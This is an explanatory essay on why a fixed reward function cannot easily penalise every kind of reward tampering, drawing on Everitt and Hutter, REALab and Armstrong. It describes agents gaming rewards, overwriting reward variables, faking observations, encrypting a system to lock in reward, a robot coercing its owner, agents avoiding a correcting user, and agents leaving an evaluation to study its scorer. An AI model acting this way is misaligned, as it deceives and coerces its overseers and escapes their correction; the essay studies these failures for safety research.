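# Why it is hard to write a reward function that punishes every kind of corruption

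## An agent whose reward function is written in advance

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, using a number, called the reward, that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent tries actions and comes to favour the ones that bring more reward. In many applications, a second program, the reward function, calculates the reward. The designer finishes the reward function before the agent starts and does not correct it afterwards.

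An agent with enough influence over its surroundings may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. It could overwrite the number in memory, rewrite the code that computes it, or put something in front of the camera the code relies on. Influences like these, which the designer did not intend, are called corruption or tampering. One response is to write a reward function that, whatever else it rewards, gives less to an agent that has corrupted anything. The designer then has to write, in advance, one fixed function under which no kind of corruption benefits the agent. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, called this a "somewhat common suggestion" and thought it would likely be hard to carry out for every kind of corruption.

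### A world of rocks and diamonds

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small example. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a toy world in the style of Sokoban, the puzzle game in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse. The agent moves about a grid that holds three rocks and one diamond, and it can push any of them. Part of the grid is a goal area. The designer wants the diamond there and the rocks elsewhere, so at each time step the reward is

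reward = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

The *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, here the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamond. An *action* is what the agent does in one step, such as moving left. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training is a search for a policy that brings a high total reward.

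A task may have no fixed end, so its total reward could be infinite. A common solution is to multiply the reward at step k by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Later rewards then count for less, and the sum stays finite. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent gets the diamond into the goal area at step 4 and leaves it there. It then receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a total of 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 6.56. If it takes until step 6, the total is about 5.31. If it also pushes a rock in, the reward at each step falls to 0. The best policy is therefore to fetch the diamond quickly and leave the rocks alone, as the designer intended.

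This version of the toy world guarantees two things that systems outside a toy world do not: the reward function takes the true state as its input, and no square on the grid lets the agent influence the function. The number that the agent receives, the *reward signal*, therefore always equals the *intended reward*, the number that the designer would give on seeing the true state.

No program has direct access to the state of the world, only to *observations* such as a camera image or a log file. An agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. The agent has to choose its next action based on this history alone, and the reward function is limited to the history too. In their 2018 model, Everitt and Hutter assume for simplicity that the agent and the reward function share the same observations.

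### The preprogrammed setup

Everitt and Hutter call a reward function *preprogrammed* if it is constructed at design time and is not updated or corrected while the agent is running. An engineer may write it by hand, often after much trial and error, or a learning algorithm may produce it from data. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward function from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. A learned function like this is still preprogrammed if the learning ends before the agent starts.

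*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes an alternative in which users train a reward model with their feedback while the agent trains on the model's rewards. This reward function becomes preprogrammed only when the developers stop the feedback and freeze the model.

Everitt and Hutter describe the preprogrammed setup with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The designer tries to express preferences about how the world should go in an initial reward function, R₀. At each step the agent's action affects the state, the state produces an observation, and the current reward function Rₜ turns the history into a reward signal rₜ. The designer intends the agent to influence its reward only through the state. But the graph also has arrows from the action to the observation, the reward function and the reward signal.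 The agent can use any of these routes to raise its reward without doing the task.

In equations, and in slightly simplified notation, the model looks like this:

- observation: oₜ = Cᵒ(O(sₜ))
- reward function: Rₜ = Cᴿ(Rₜ₋₁)
- reward signal: rₜ = Cʳ(Rₜ(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ))

O is the observation function, which maps a state to what the sensors report. Each C is a corruption function, and its form at a given step depends on the state and on the agent's action. Normally every C is the identity, meaning that it returns its input unchanged. The observation is then whatever the sensors ought to report, the reward function is the one from the step before, and the signal is that function's output. A corruption is a step at which some action makes one of the Cs do something else. The second equation also shows why a change to the reward function is more serious than a change to a single reward: Rₜ is the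 starting point for Rₜ₊₁, so the change persists. (The full model has two more corruption functions, for the observation function O and for the agent's own way of valuing policies.)

In the graph these extra arrows are dashed because the exact relation between an action and its unintended effects is typically unknown. Everitt and Hutter add that known effects are easy to prevent. If the designer can block the routes she knows about, a penalty is most useful against routes that nobody has described yet, which are also the hardest to write a penalty for.

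The designer also cannot find the corruptions by studying the environment alone. Everitt and Hutter point out in the later paper that a list of states, actions and transition probabilities does not determine which actions count as tampering with the reward function. Someone has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and which influences on it are legitimate. Someone also has to decide which influences on the agent's observations are legitimate. A robot changes the relation between the world and its camera image both when it turns its head and when it tapes a picture over the lens, but people object only to the tape.

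The model assumes an ideal agent that does not know which environment it is in. The agent spreads its belief over a class of possible environments and picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. It has no incentive to use a corruption if no policy that uses it has the highest expected total. Everitt and Hutter concede that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian, and they warn against reading too much into such results for neural networks. They study the ideal case because they expect more capable agents to come closer to it.

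### What it means to oppose a corruption

Definition 17 of the 2018 report makes the designer's aim precise. A reward function is *indifferent* to corruption if it does not depend on the agent's actions. It *opposes* a type of corruption if it does depend on the actions and assigns a lower value to histories that contain corruptions of that type. It *promotes* that type if it assigns such histories a higher value.

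Actions matter so much in this definition because an observation alone is poor evidence of where it came from. An image of a diamond in the goal area can be the same whether the diamond is there or the agent has stuck a photograph on the lens. A record of what the agent did just before the image appeared might distinguish the two cases. The rocks-and-diamonds formula has no term for actions, so it counts as indifferent. To make it oppose any corruption, the designer would have to add a penalty, a term that lowers the reward when the history shows a corruption.

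A reward function can also oppose one type of corruption but not another. For example, it might oppose edits to its own code but give a history with a photograph on a lens the same value as one without. This function isn't indifferent to photographs under the definition, because it depends on actions. None of the three labels covers this case, although it is the one a designer is most likely to produce by accident. The definition also doesn't specify how large the difference in value must be. When Everitt and Hutter use it in a proof, they need only that some other history receives a higher value.

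### The claim and its standing

Theorem 20 concerns an agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function. It implies that a future containing a corruption this function opposes can never be the best one, so the agent's protection depends on which types of corruption the function opposes. (Theorem 19 indicates that a penalty is not an effective defence against an agent that maximises the reward signal itself.) Directly after the proof of Theorem 20, in an appendix, Everitt and Hutter observe that it is "likely hard to design reward functions" that punish all kinds of corruption, and they move on to a different device that does not need such a function.

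The paper makes the claim only in that one sentence, without proving it or explaining what "hard" means. The main text offers some indirect support. Its summary of the preprogrammed setup lists corrupted observations and misspecified reward functions as problems that appear hard to address in that setup, and gives them as the reason for studying setups with a human in the loop.

The source is a technical report from June 2018, with a note on its title page that the 2019 paper supersedes it. That paper, revised in 2021, rebuilds the analysis on causal influence diagrams (causal graphs with special nodes for decisions and for what the agent is trying to maximise) and mostly uses the term "tampering" where the report used "corruption". The note does not retract the report, and the revised paper still leaves open "the problem of specifying a good reward function in the first place". Even so,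 the remark should be read as the informed judgement of two people who had worked through the formal side of the problem, not as a theorem.

A suitable reward function may exist even if it is hard to write. Leike and colleagues give a short argument that some reward function avoids unwanted incentives in general. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as the user would wish. If H is not empty, define a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward will stay inside H, at least where some policy can reliably do so.

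The argument is sound, but it assumes that the designer can already say which histories belong to H, and for that she must know what every form of misbehaviour looks like in a history. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a learned reward model must also be able to represent the function, learn it from a realistic amount of data and generalise correctly, and that the agent trained on it must end up close to the behaviour it rewards.

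### Corruption and bad specification

A reward function can also fail without any interference. The usual example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also received reward for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) explains that this changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over. The boat also crashed into other boats. The designers had written the wrong reward function. The agent had corrupted nothing, and the function computed what they had written from accurate information about the game.

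Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming, as opposed to reward tampering, and use reward hacking to cover both. Agents can game learned reward functions too. Leike and colleagues report an Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the frozen model's reward went up while the actual game score plummeted. There was no further user feedback to close the loopholes that the agent found.

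Gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward function. The 2019 paper by Everitt and Hutter gives the example of an elevator whose reward is minus the total time people spend waiting for it. The best policy is to pick people up quickly and never let them out. Adding travel time to the formula fixes this, but then the elevator neglects the upper floors at busy hours. It behaves sensibly only after the designer also squares the times. When the reward function is preprogrammed, the designer has to make all such repairs before launch. A better description of the task does not help against tampering, because an agent that can replace the reward function or feed it false inputs can get around a perfect description as easily as a poor one.

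A penalty for corruption would likewise not have changed the boat's behavior. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, if a designer carelessly rewards *any* object in the goal area, the agent will push rocks into it, and a penalty for tampering won't stop it because the agent hasn't tampered with anything. If she writes the right formula and the agent finds a way to flip the sign of the rock term, the rocks end up in the same place, but the agent has corrupted the reward function.

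The distinction is less clear for observations. Everitt and Hutter (2019) note that an agent that fakes its observations can be seen as gaming a badly specified reward function, one that rewards seeing a diamond without checking that the observation is genuine. A penalty is also part of the reward function, so any corruption it fails to cover is a specification mistake of the same kind as the green blocks. A designer who adds a penalty has to describe both the task and the tampering correctly.

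## Listing the ways the reward can be corrupted

A designer who wants to punish corruption has to know what to punish, so she might begin by making a list. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report describes a procedure for this, in which the designer draws a diagram of everything between the agent's actions and its reward, then asks what could go wrong with each part.

### The audit

The diagram is a causal graph. If the agent runs in the same world it acts on, the graph has to include the agent and its components, because the agent's actions could affect its own memory or code. The graph also needs a separate node for every causal relationship the agent could change.

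The relationships are easy to overlook because a causal graph normally shows them only as arrows. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake sets off the alarm, and the security company then calls. Arrows from the burglar and the earthquake to the alarm can describe this, but not a burglar who rewires the alarm so that it never rings. To include that, the graph needs a node for the alarm's function, the rule by which burglars and earthquakes make it ring. The reward function has its own node in the preprogrammed graph for the same reason.

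For each node that is a function, the designer then asks whether it could be misspecified or misled, and whether the agent's actions or anything else could modify it. For each node that is a signal or a state, the designer asks whether it could be misleading, and whether the agent's actions or anything else could *inappropriately* modify it. The word "inappropriately" is needed because the agent is supposed to modify the state of the world, so even at this stage the designer has to judge which changes are appropriate.

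### Five places to interfere

The audit identifies five places where an agent with a preprogrammed reward function can interfere. One example concerns the reward signal. An automated system administrator monitors memory and storage, opens and blocks ports, and installs security patches. Its designers wrote a reward function that covers both the system's performance and its integrity. They trained the program rigorously before deployment, and it continues to learn afterwards. While examining a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing this variable. It then begins to encrypt the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again.

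The reward function in this story already values the integrity of the system, which is close to what a penalty for corruption would do. This makes no difference, because the program maximises the reward signal and has found a way to set it without the function. It is also hard to distinguish corruption from legitimate work, since administrators read memory, change variables and encrypt disks for good reasons. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulation platform for studying tampering and warns that accidental tampering may be very difficult to avoid when the feedback mechanism is made of things the agent has to handle in its task.

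Everitt and Hutter give examples for the first four nodes, most of them hypothetical, and discuss the agent's policy in more general terms.

| Node | The agent changes it | It is wrong without any change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The administrator program overwrites the variable that holds its reward. | The signal passes on the output of a badly written reward function. |
| Reward function | An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives maximum reward. | In the video game RoadRunner, an agent prefers dying at the end of level one to playing the harder level two. |
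| Observation | A factory robot puts up coloured tape in a pattern that convinces the reward function that the task is done. | A vacuum cleaner that gets reward for seeing no dirt points its sensors at a clean part of the room. |
| Observation function | A surveillance agent that gets reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras. | A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. |
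| The agent's policy | A self-improving agent damages the code that chooses its actions. | The agent's way of valuing policies ignores the possibility that its reward function will change. |

A penalty for corruption addresses only cases where the agent changes something. Changes to the reward function, the observation function, and the agent's way of valuing policies persist. But the agent gets a new reward signal and a new observation at each step, so to keep profiting from changing either one, it has to interfere each time or leave something in place that interferes for it.

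The designer cannot leave any kind of corruption off the list as minor. Everitt and Hutter observe that in each of their examples the agent loses virtually all of its incentive to do what the designer wanted. However, they consider a change to the agent's values worse than most accidents. After an accident with a sensor or a motor, the world is usually about as good, by the original standard, as if the agent had never existed, while an agent with corrupted values will probably make it worse.

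### Other ways to divide the list

The later paper by Everitt and Hutter replaces the five types with two. *Reward function tampering* covers inappropriate influence on the program that computes the reward, on its output, and on any feedback that trains it. *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function) covers inappropriate influence on the program's information about the world. The overwritten variable and the home-made update are reward function tampering, while the coloured tape and the short-circuited cameras are RF-input tampering. The agent's policy is no longer listed separately, because the paper is about tampering with the reward.

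Little is lost by putting the reward signal and the reward function together. As Kumar and colleagues point out, changing the function is no different from changing its output at every step if the agent sees the same numbers in both cases. Their own formal model has only one type of corruption:

observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback)

Here a query is a question the agent can put to whoever provides the feedback. The corruption function c includes anything that makes the observed feedback differ from the true feedback, whether a hardware failure or a manipulated supervisor.

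The designer can choose how many types of corruption to list, because Everitt and Hutter's rules for causal graphs allow her to merge several nodes into one or expand a node that represents a complicated process into several. A list with the single entry "c" is complete by definition, but it doesn't help her work out what to look for. If she splits the reward function into source code, compiler and processor, she gets more specific entries, but also more places where she could forget something.

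Much of the literature uses the older word *wireheading* for some or all of these types. It comes from experiments by Olds and Milner (1954), who put electrodes into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats could press a bar to switch on the current, and they kept pressing it, forgetting to eat and sleep.

Authors disagree about what wireheading would be in a machine. Everitt and Hutter describe the classic case as an agent that increases its reward variable directly. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that the precise analogue is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent control its own observations. Everitt and Hutter class the delusion box as input tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the part of reward hacking that involves tampering with the observation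 channel, though the same passage also includes interfering with how rewards are computed.

These differences matter when somebody claims that an agent does not wirehead. The claim could cover tampering with the reward variable but not with the cameras, or the reverse. A penalty based on one definition of wireheading leaves the agent free to do what only another definition covers.

### Why the list stays open

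Whichever division the designer chooses, each entry covers a great many physical acts. REALab shows this because its simulated world has no protected channel for rewards. The simulation stores each reward in a *register*, an object in the same space as the agent. The usual register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the reward is the difference between their positions along one axis. The program that provides the feedback writes a reward by placing the offset block at the right distance from the base block's *original* position. The agent reads the reward from the blocks' current positions.

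Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the program writes a reward of 1 by placing the offset block at position 1. If the agent has pushed the base block to −5, it reads a reward of 1 − (−5) = 6. At the next step the program writes 0 and the agent reads 5, and every later reading is also too high by 5. If the agent pushes the offset block instead, the error disappears the next time the program writes a reward. The agent can push, carry or throw either block, in any direction and at any moment. The causal graph represents all these actions with a single arrow from the action to the reward signal.

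Kumar and colleagues summarise experiments in which agents had to collect apples in such a world. A standard reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off, because moving a block changed the observed reward far more than collecting an apple did. Another agent received advice on the value of each action and took the highest-rated action at each step. It mostly gathered apples as intended, but when an apple lay next to a register, it picked up the register too. A designer who had watched this agent only in the open part of the room would have seen no corruption to add to her list.

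Acts like these can exist even when the agent has only a few buttons to press. Everitt and Hutter mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a specific sequence of moves. A capable agent might be able to use it to set the score directly. A list of forbidden moves would help little, because each move in the sequence may be ordinary.

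The audit also covers only what the designer has put in the graph. In a hypothetical example from the 2018 report, the owner of a household robot rewards it with a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends its signals over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. A designer who had drawn the remote and the channel, but not the owner, would have found nothing wrong. Everitt and Hutter include a node for the owner and note in a footnote that the owner's memory could have had one too.

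They also acknowledge that their procedure takes the agent's channels for sensing and acting as given. A sufficiently clever agent might build new sensors and new ways to act, and use them to produce observations that the reward function scores highly. The ideal agent in their model cannot do this, because it searches only among policies that turn its original observations into its original actions. It is an open question whether a real program would stay within these limits.

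In an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), an evolutionary algorithm searched for an electronic circuit that oscillates. One of the circuits it found worked as a radio instead, producing its oscillating output by picking up signals from nearby computers. A diagram of the circuit board would not have included those computers.

Agents have also gone beyond the limits of a test to learn about its scoring. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concerns agents that went outside a security evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that these agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

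### Corruption depends on what the designer intended

Even if a designer could list every physical act available to the agent, she would still have to mark which ones are corruptions. The same act can be a corruption for one designer and not for another. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether one person presses a button. The developers have invited him to help test the AI, and he is supposed to press the button if it behaves well. The AI tricks him into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

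But suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want him to press the button so that he will go away. The same software, behaving the same way, now does exactly what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. He suspects that something similar is true of other safety problems, such as limiting an AI's impact on the world or making it accept correction.

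If he is right, nobody can write a single penalty for corruption that works for every task, because the penalty has to at least partly describe what the designer wants, which she was already struggling to write down.

Everitt and Hutter's later definition of reward function tampering has the same dependence. The designer assumes that certain conditions will hold, under which the agent's actual reward function will match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs that the designer has to add to the Markov decision process, the standard model of the environment.

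One version of the rocks-and-diamonds world shows how this works. The reward at each step is

reward = p × (number of diamonds in the goal area) + q × (number of rocks in the goal area),

where p and q are each either +1 or −1. Each has its own tile on the grid, and it flips when the agent stands on that tile. At the start, the function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. On another tile there is a user, who sets p to +1 and q to −1 when the agent comes by. A standard agent gets the most reward by making both numbers +1 and then collecting everything. The designer's conditions are that the agent does not visit the parameter tiles and does not walk around the user.

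Walking around the user doesn't change the reward function. It counts as tampering only because the designer expected the agent to pass by and receive the correction. A preprogrammed reward function gets no such corrections, but the parameter tiles raise the same issue. They work like any other switch on the grid, and in a puzzle game about finding hidden switches, the agent would be supposed to stand on them.

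It is hard even to say what changes when an observation is corrupted. If a designer defines a working camera as one that shows whatever is in front of the lens, the camera still counts as working when an agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of it. Everitt and Hutter therefore look at how the observation relates to the *task-relevant features* of the state, such as the position of the diamond. Roughly, the test is whether the image would change if someone moved the real diamond. Normally it would, but with the picture in the way it would stay the same.

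The definition counts a change as tampering only if it goes beyond an intended range of variation, so that a turned head does not count. The designer has to specify both the relevant features and the range.

Kumar and colleagues can record everything that happens in their simulation, but they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with the feedback mechanism from one that fails to maintain it. They measure the difference between the value the program writes to a register and the value the agent then reads. Because random exploration can also move the blocks, they recommend comparing the result with that of a baseline agent. Outside a simulation, a designer rarely has a trustworthy record of the true value to compare against.

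In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong later looked for what the clear cases have in common. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets reward for increasing air pressure. The AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who set its reward, or builds small domes around the world's barometers and pumps air into them. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading, because the AI is acting on the whole atmosphere, as its goal required. On his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and the channel no longer measures it afterwards.

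"Narrow" here means narrow compared with the goal, and Armstrong accepts that there is no sharp boundary. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome covers the planet, the AI is no longer wireheading, but it is hard to say when it stopped. He would also judge the same behaviour differently in different settings. The boat in CoastRunners is probably not wireheading, because there is little to do in its world except hit targets. An agent that found a comparable trick in SimCity, a much richer city-building game, would be closer to wireheading.

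A commenter on the post objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the doubtful cases might never arise. That may be true without a penalty, but a penalty changes which action is best. If it punishes small domes and has to stop at some size, an agent may do best by building domes just large enough to escape it.

Another commenter prefers to drop the word wireheading and ask whether the agent tampers with its reward function, its observations, or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. The commenter considers terms like "reward function tampering" fairly clear even without a full definition. Sorting corruption by its target may answer the worry that the list never ends. There may be endless ways to fool a camera, but they all tamper with observations, so a finite list of types could be enough.

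The reply works for safeguards that deal with a whole type of corruption at once. A designer who can build an agent with no incentive to change its reward function does not need to know whether it would have edited the code or faked an update. Physical separation can work similarly. Kumar and colleagues consider the feedback in many current systems secure, for instance where a robot works away from the machines that calculate its reward. Everitt and Hutter do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

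A penalty cannot rely on types in this way. It is part of a function that takes a history and returns a number, so it has to detect the particular thing the agent did. To penalise observation corruption as a whole, the function must give a lower value to histories in which the agent puts a photograph on the lens, sticks coloured tape on the wall, short-circuits the camera, or uses a trick that nobody has tried yet. The designer may identify all five types correctly and still not know every trick that belongs to each type.

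## Choosing what the agent maximises, so that the penalty still counts

A penalty in the reward function restrains an agent only if the function's output affects the agent's decisions. Whether it does depends on the quantity the agent maximises, which the designer chooses separately from the reward function. Everitt and Hutter compare two such quantities in their 2018 report. With the same reward function and penalty, an agent that maximises one can profit from corruptions that the penalty punishes, while an agent that maximises the other has much less reason to attempt them.

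### Two sums

A standard reinforcement learning agent is a reward-signal agent. It maximises the discounted sum of the numbers it will receive:

U_signal = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A current-function agent ignores future reward signals. At time t it takes the reward function it has at that moment, Rₜ, and applies it to every history it predicts:

U_current = γRₜ(a₁o₁) + γ²Rₜ(a₁o₁a₂o₂) + γ³Rₜ(a₁o₁a₂o₂a₃o₃) + …

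The two sums are equal as long as nothing changes the reward function or the signal. But suppose the agent considers a plan to replace the reward function at step 10. The signal r₁₁ would then come from the new function, and U_signal would count it like any other reward. U_current would still use the old function at step 11, because the subscript on R stays at t however far ahead the agent looks. Everitt and Hutter describe the reward-signal agent as simulating the evaluations it would receive, while the current-function agent simulates what would happen and evaluates that with its current reward function.

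### How a reward-signal agent escapes the penalty

Theorem 19 concerns histories in which every reward signal is 1, the highest value the model allows. Any such history is optimal for a reward-signal agent, no matter which corruptions it contains or what the original reward function punished.

This paragraph expands the published proof, which is one line long. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so U_signal cannot exceed γ + γ² + γ³ + …, the total for a reward of 1 at every step. A history whose signals are all 1 reaches that limit. U_signal depends only on the signals, not on actions, observations or the reward function, so it makes no difference how the signals came to be 1.

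The penalty stops counting because it is part of the reward function, which can affect U_signal only through the signals it produces. An agent that has replaced the function or overwritten the signal no longer receives those signals. Using the definition of opposing corruption, Lemma 18 states that U_signal is indifferent to corruption even if the reward function opposes it.

The theorem does not imply that a reward-signal agent always corrupts something. An honest history with a reward of 1 at every step is just as good as a perfect corrupt one, and the corrupt one is irrelevant if the agent cannot bring it about. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a penalty is not effective against agents with a high ability to cause corruption.

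A small example shows how little the penalty may cost such an agent. Honest work earns r per step. Replacing the reward function takes one step, for which the old function gives the lowest possible reward, 0. After that, the new function gives 1 at every step. If the present step counts as step 0, so that its reward keeps its full weight, the two plans are worth:

- honest work: r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)
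- replacement: 0 + γ + γ² + … = γ / (1 − γ)

Replacement is worth more than honest work whenever γ is greater than r. With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 6 and replacement 9. An agent that gives more weight to the future is harder to deter. At γ = 0.99, honest work would have to earn at least 0.99 per step to be worth as much as replacement.

In this example, a punishment of five steps at 0 would be long enough, because it would bring the value of replacement down to 0.9⁵ / 0.1, or about 5.9, just below the value of honest work. But the function that should impose the punishment is gone after the first step, so it can't impose the other four.

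Assuming that the agent receives 0 for even one step favours the designer. In the equations of the 2018 model, an action that changes the reward function takes effect before the reward for that step is calculated. The new function could therefore give 1 immediately, which would make replacement worth 10. A heavier penalty in the old function would not help, because the agent would never receive it.

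Theorem 21 shows, by the same proof, that the problem also arises when a human gives the agent its reward by remote control. This holds even if the human punishes corruption, since the agent may be able to corrupt the human or the signal.

### Judging the future by the present function

Now give the same choice to a current-function agent. Suppose its present function assigns 0 to the step on which the agent replaces it, 0.6 to a step of honest work and 0 to a step of idleness. The agents then score three plans as follows:

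| Plan | Reward-signal agent | Current-function agent |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the function, then keep working | 9 | 5.4 |
| Replace the function, then do nothing | 9 | 0 |

The current-function agent rejects both plans that involve replacement. It can predict that the new function will keep producing 1s, but it does not include them in its sum. A wasted step reduces the 6 to 5.4, and the total would be even lower if the old function kept deducting reward for a past replacement.

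Such an agent would be better off, by its own measure, if its present reward function were more generous, but this gives it no incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter explain in the later paper that the present function is already in place when the agent acts. The agent can only influence later functions, which do not count towards what it maximises.

Theorem 20 is the general result. If every reward signal in a history is 1 from now on, that history is optimal for the current-function agent only if the present function also gives it 1 at every step. This requires that the history contain no corruption of a type the present function opposes. If it did, the function would by definition give some other history a higher value, so this one could not be optimal. Unlike U_signal, U_current depends on how the reward function treats corruption, so the penalty counts because the agent applies the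 function that contains it.

The theorem gives no protection against a corruption that the current reward function does not penalise. This matters less for changes to the reward signal or the reward function, because U_current does not depend on future signals or future functions. But it does depend on observations, so a current-function agent with no penalty for putting a photograph on the lens can still get a high value by doing so. The penalty therefore has to cover observation corruption.

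An agent may also use a corruption that the function opposes. The theorem rules out such corruptions only in histories with a perfect score, which a real agent may be unable to get. Suppose the function gives 1 per step for a real diamond in the goal area and 0.8 per step for a photograph of one, so it opposes photographs. If the diamond is stuck and the best honest alternative earns 0.6 per step, the agent will use the photograph, which earns 8 over ten steps instead of 6.

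### Where the idea comes from

Everitt and Hutter trace this design to Schmidhuber (2007), who may have been the first to encounter the problem. He was designing Gödel machines, agents that can rewrite any part of their own source code, including the reward function. To solve the problem, he had the agent evaluate simulated futures with its current reward function. Dewey (2011) discussed a related design, observation-utility maximisation, in which the agent optimises a reward function of its whole history.

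Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed a similar approach, "model lookahead", in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An agent that plans with a model of the world could be rewarded for the future states it anticipates rather than for its current state. The reward function could then punish a plan to replace it while it is still in place, since it cannot do so afterwards. They compared this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but does not want to become an addict.

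Model lookahead still relies on a function that gives the bad plan a low score. The current-function agent in the table above would reject the third plan even without a penalty, because a lifetime of idleness scores badly under a function that rewards work.

### What the agent needs in order to do this

A standard agent receives a numerical reward for what it has just done. A current-function agent must also evaluate histories that have not happened. It therefore needs access to the reward function itself and, normally, an explicit model of the world to predict those histories.

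Many practical agents are *model-free*. They learn to estimate the total reward that will follow each action, without a separate model of what the action does. The estimate combines a prediction about the world with an evaluation of it, and Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to separate the two. They called how to build a model-free current-function agent an interesting open question.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment that answers this question for a simple case. In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You, the agent can change the rules by pushing words. At the start, the position of the word "reward" means that the agent gets reward for diamonds. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can get more reward by pushing the word until rocks count instead.

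A standard agent quickly learned to do this. The current-function agent left the word alone and collected less reward, but it was much better at gathering diamonds, which is what the designers wanted.

This current-function agent was model-free. It learned one estimate for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and it maximised whichever one the current reward rule selected. If it pushed the word by accident, it would switch to maximising rocks.

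The method works because every possible reward function in this world combines two quantities that the designers knew in advance. To include a penalty, they would need a third estimate, for the amount of corruption, and something would have to count the corruptions while the agent learned. An agent with a world model doesn't need separate estimates, but its reward function still has to recognise a corruption in a predicted history. Everitt and colleagues thought that most model-based algorithms would be relatively easy to convert into current-function agents, and that model-free ones might be harder.

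### Whether the agent plans around changes

A current-function agent always uses the reward function it has at the time. If that function changes, the agent may spend a while pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should take it into account when it plans.

Everitt and Hutter call an agent *TI-considering* if it does (TI stands for time-inconsistency). It predicts that a later version of itself will act on a later reward function. A *TI-ignoring* agent chooses its next action as if it would keep following its present plan for ever. The 2018 report calls the same two designs self-corruption aware and self-corruption unaware, and defines them by the expected value each assigns to a policy π:

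- aware: E[U | do(πₜ = π)]
- unaware: E[U | do(πₜ = πₜ₊₁ = πₜ₊₂ = … = π)]

Here do(…) means that the agent sets the policy to π and predicts what follows. The aware agent sets the policy only for the current step, so its prediction includes anything that may change the policy later. The unaware agent fixes the policy at every future step.

The difference is clearest without a penalty. Suppose that replacing the reward function takes no time and that the present function neither punishes nor rewards the replacement. An aware agent foresees that it would stop working afterwards. That scores 0 under the present function, against 6 for honest work, so the agent protects the function. An unaware agent assumes that it would go on working and scores both plans at 6, so it has no reason to make the change or to prevent it.

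Everitt and Hutter say that a reward function that punishes every corruption is likely hard to design, then turn immediately to self-corruption awareness. An agent with this awareness protects its reward function because it can foresee the consequences of losing it, so nobody has to list the ways that could happen.

This works only with the current-function objective. A reward-signal agent can be fully aware and still have no incentive to preserve its reward function, because its best policy is to get the highest signals from whatever function it ends up with. It will preserve its aim of maximising those signals, and may replace the function to increase them.

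In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds world with changeable parameters, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent passes the user. A TI-considering current-function agent avoids the parameter tiles, but it also avoids the user, so it keeps the mistaken function and gathers rocks. A TI-ignoring agent neither seeks out the parameter tiles nor avoids the user, so the user corrects its function and it gathers diamonds as intended.

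The TI-considering design looks attractive when the reward function is preprogrammed, because no user corrects it. Such an agent would resist hackers who tried to take over its reward function, and it would be careful when it modified itself. But it would protect a faulty function just as well, so the designer would have to get the penalty and the rest of the function right before launch. A TI-ignoring agent would at least not resist if the designer decided to correct the function after all, though Everitt and Hutter warn that the correction might not reach any helper agents it had already built.

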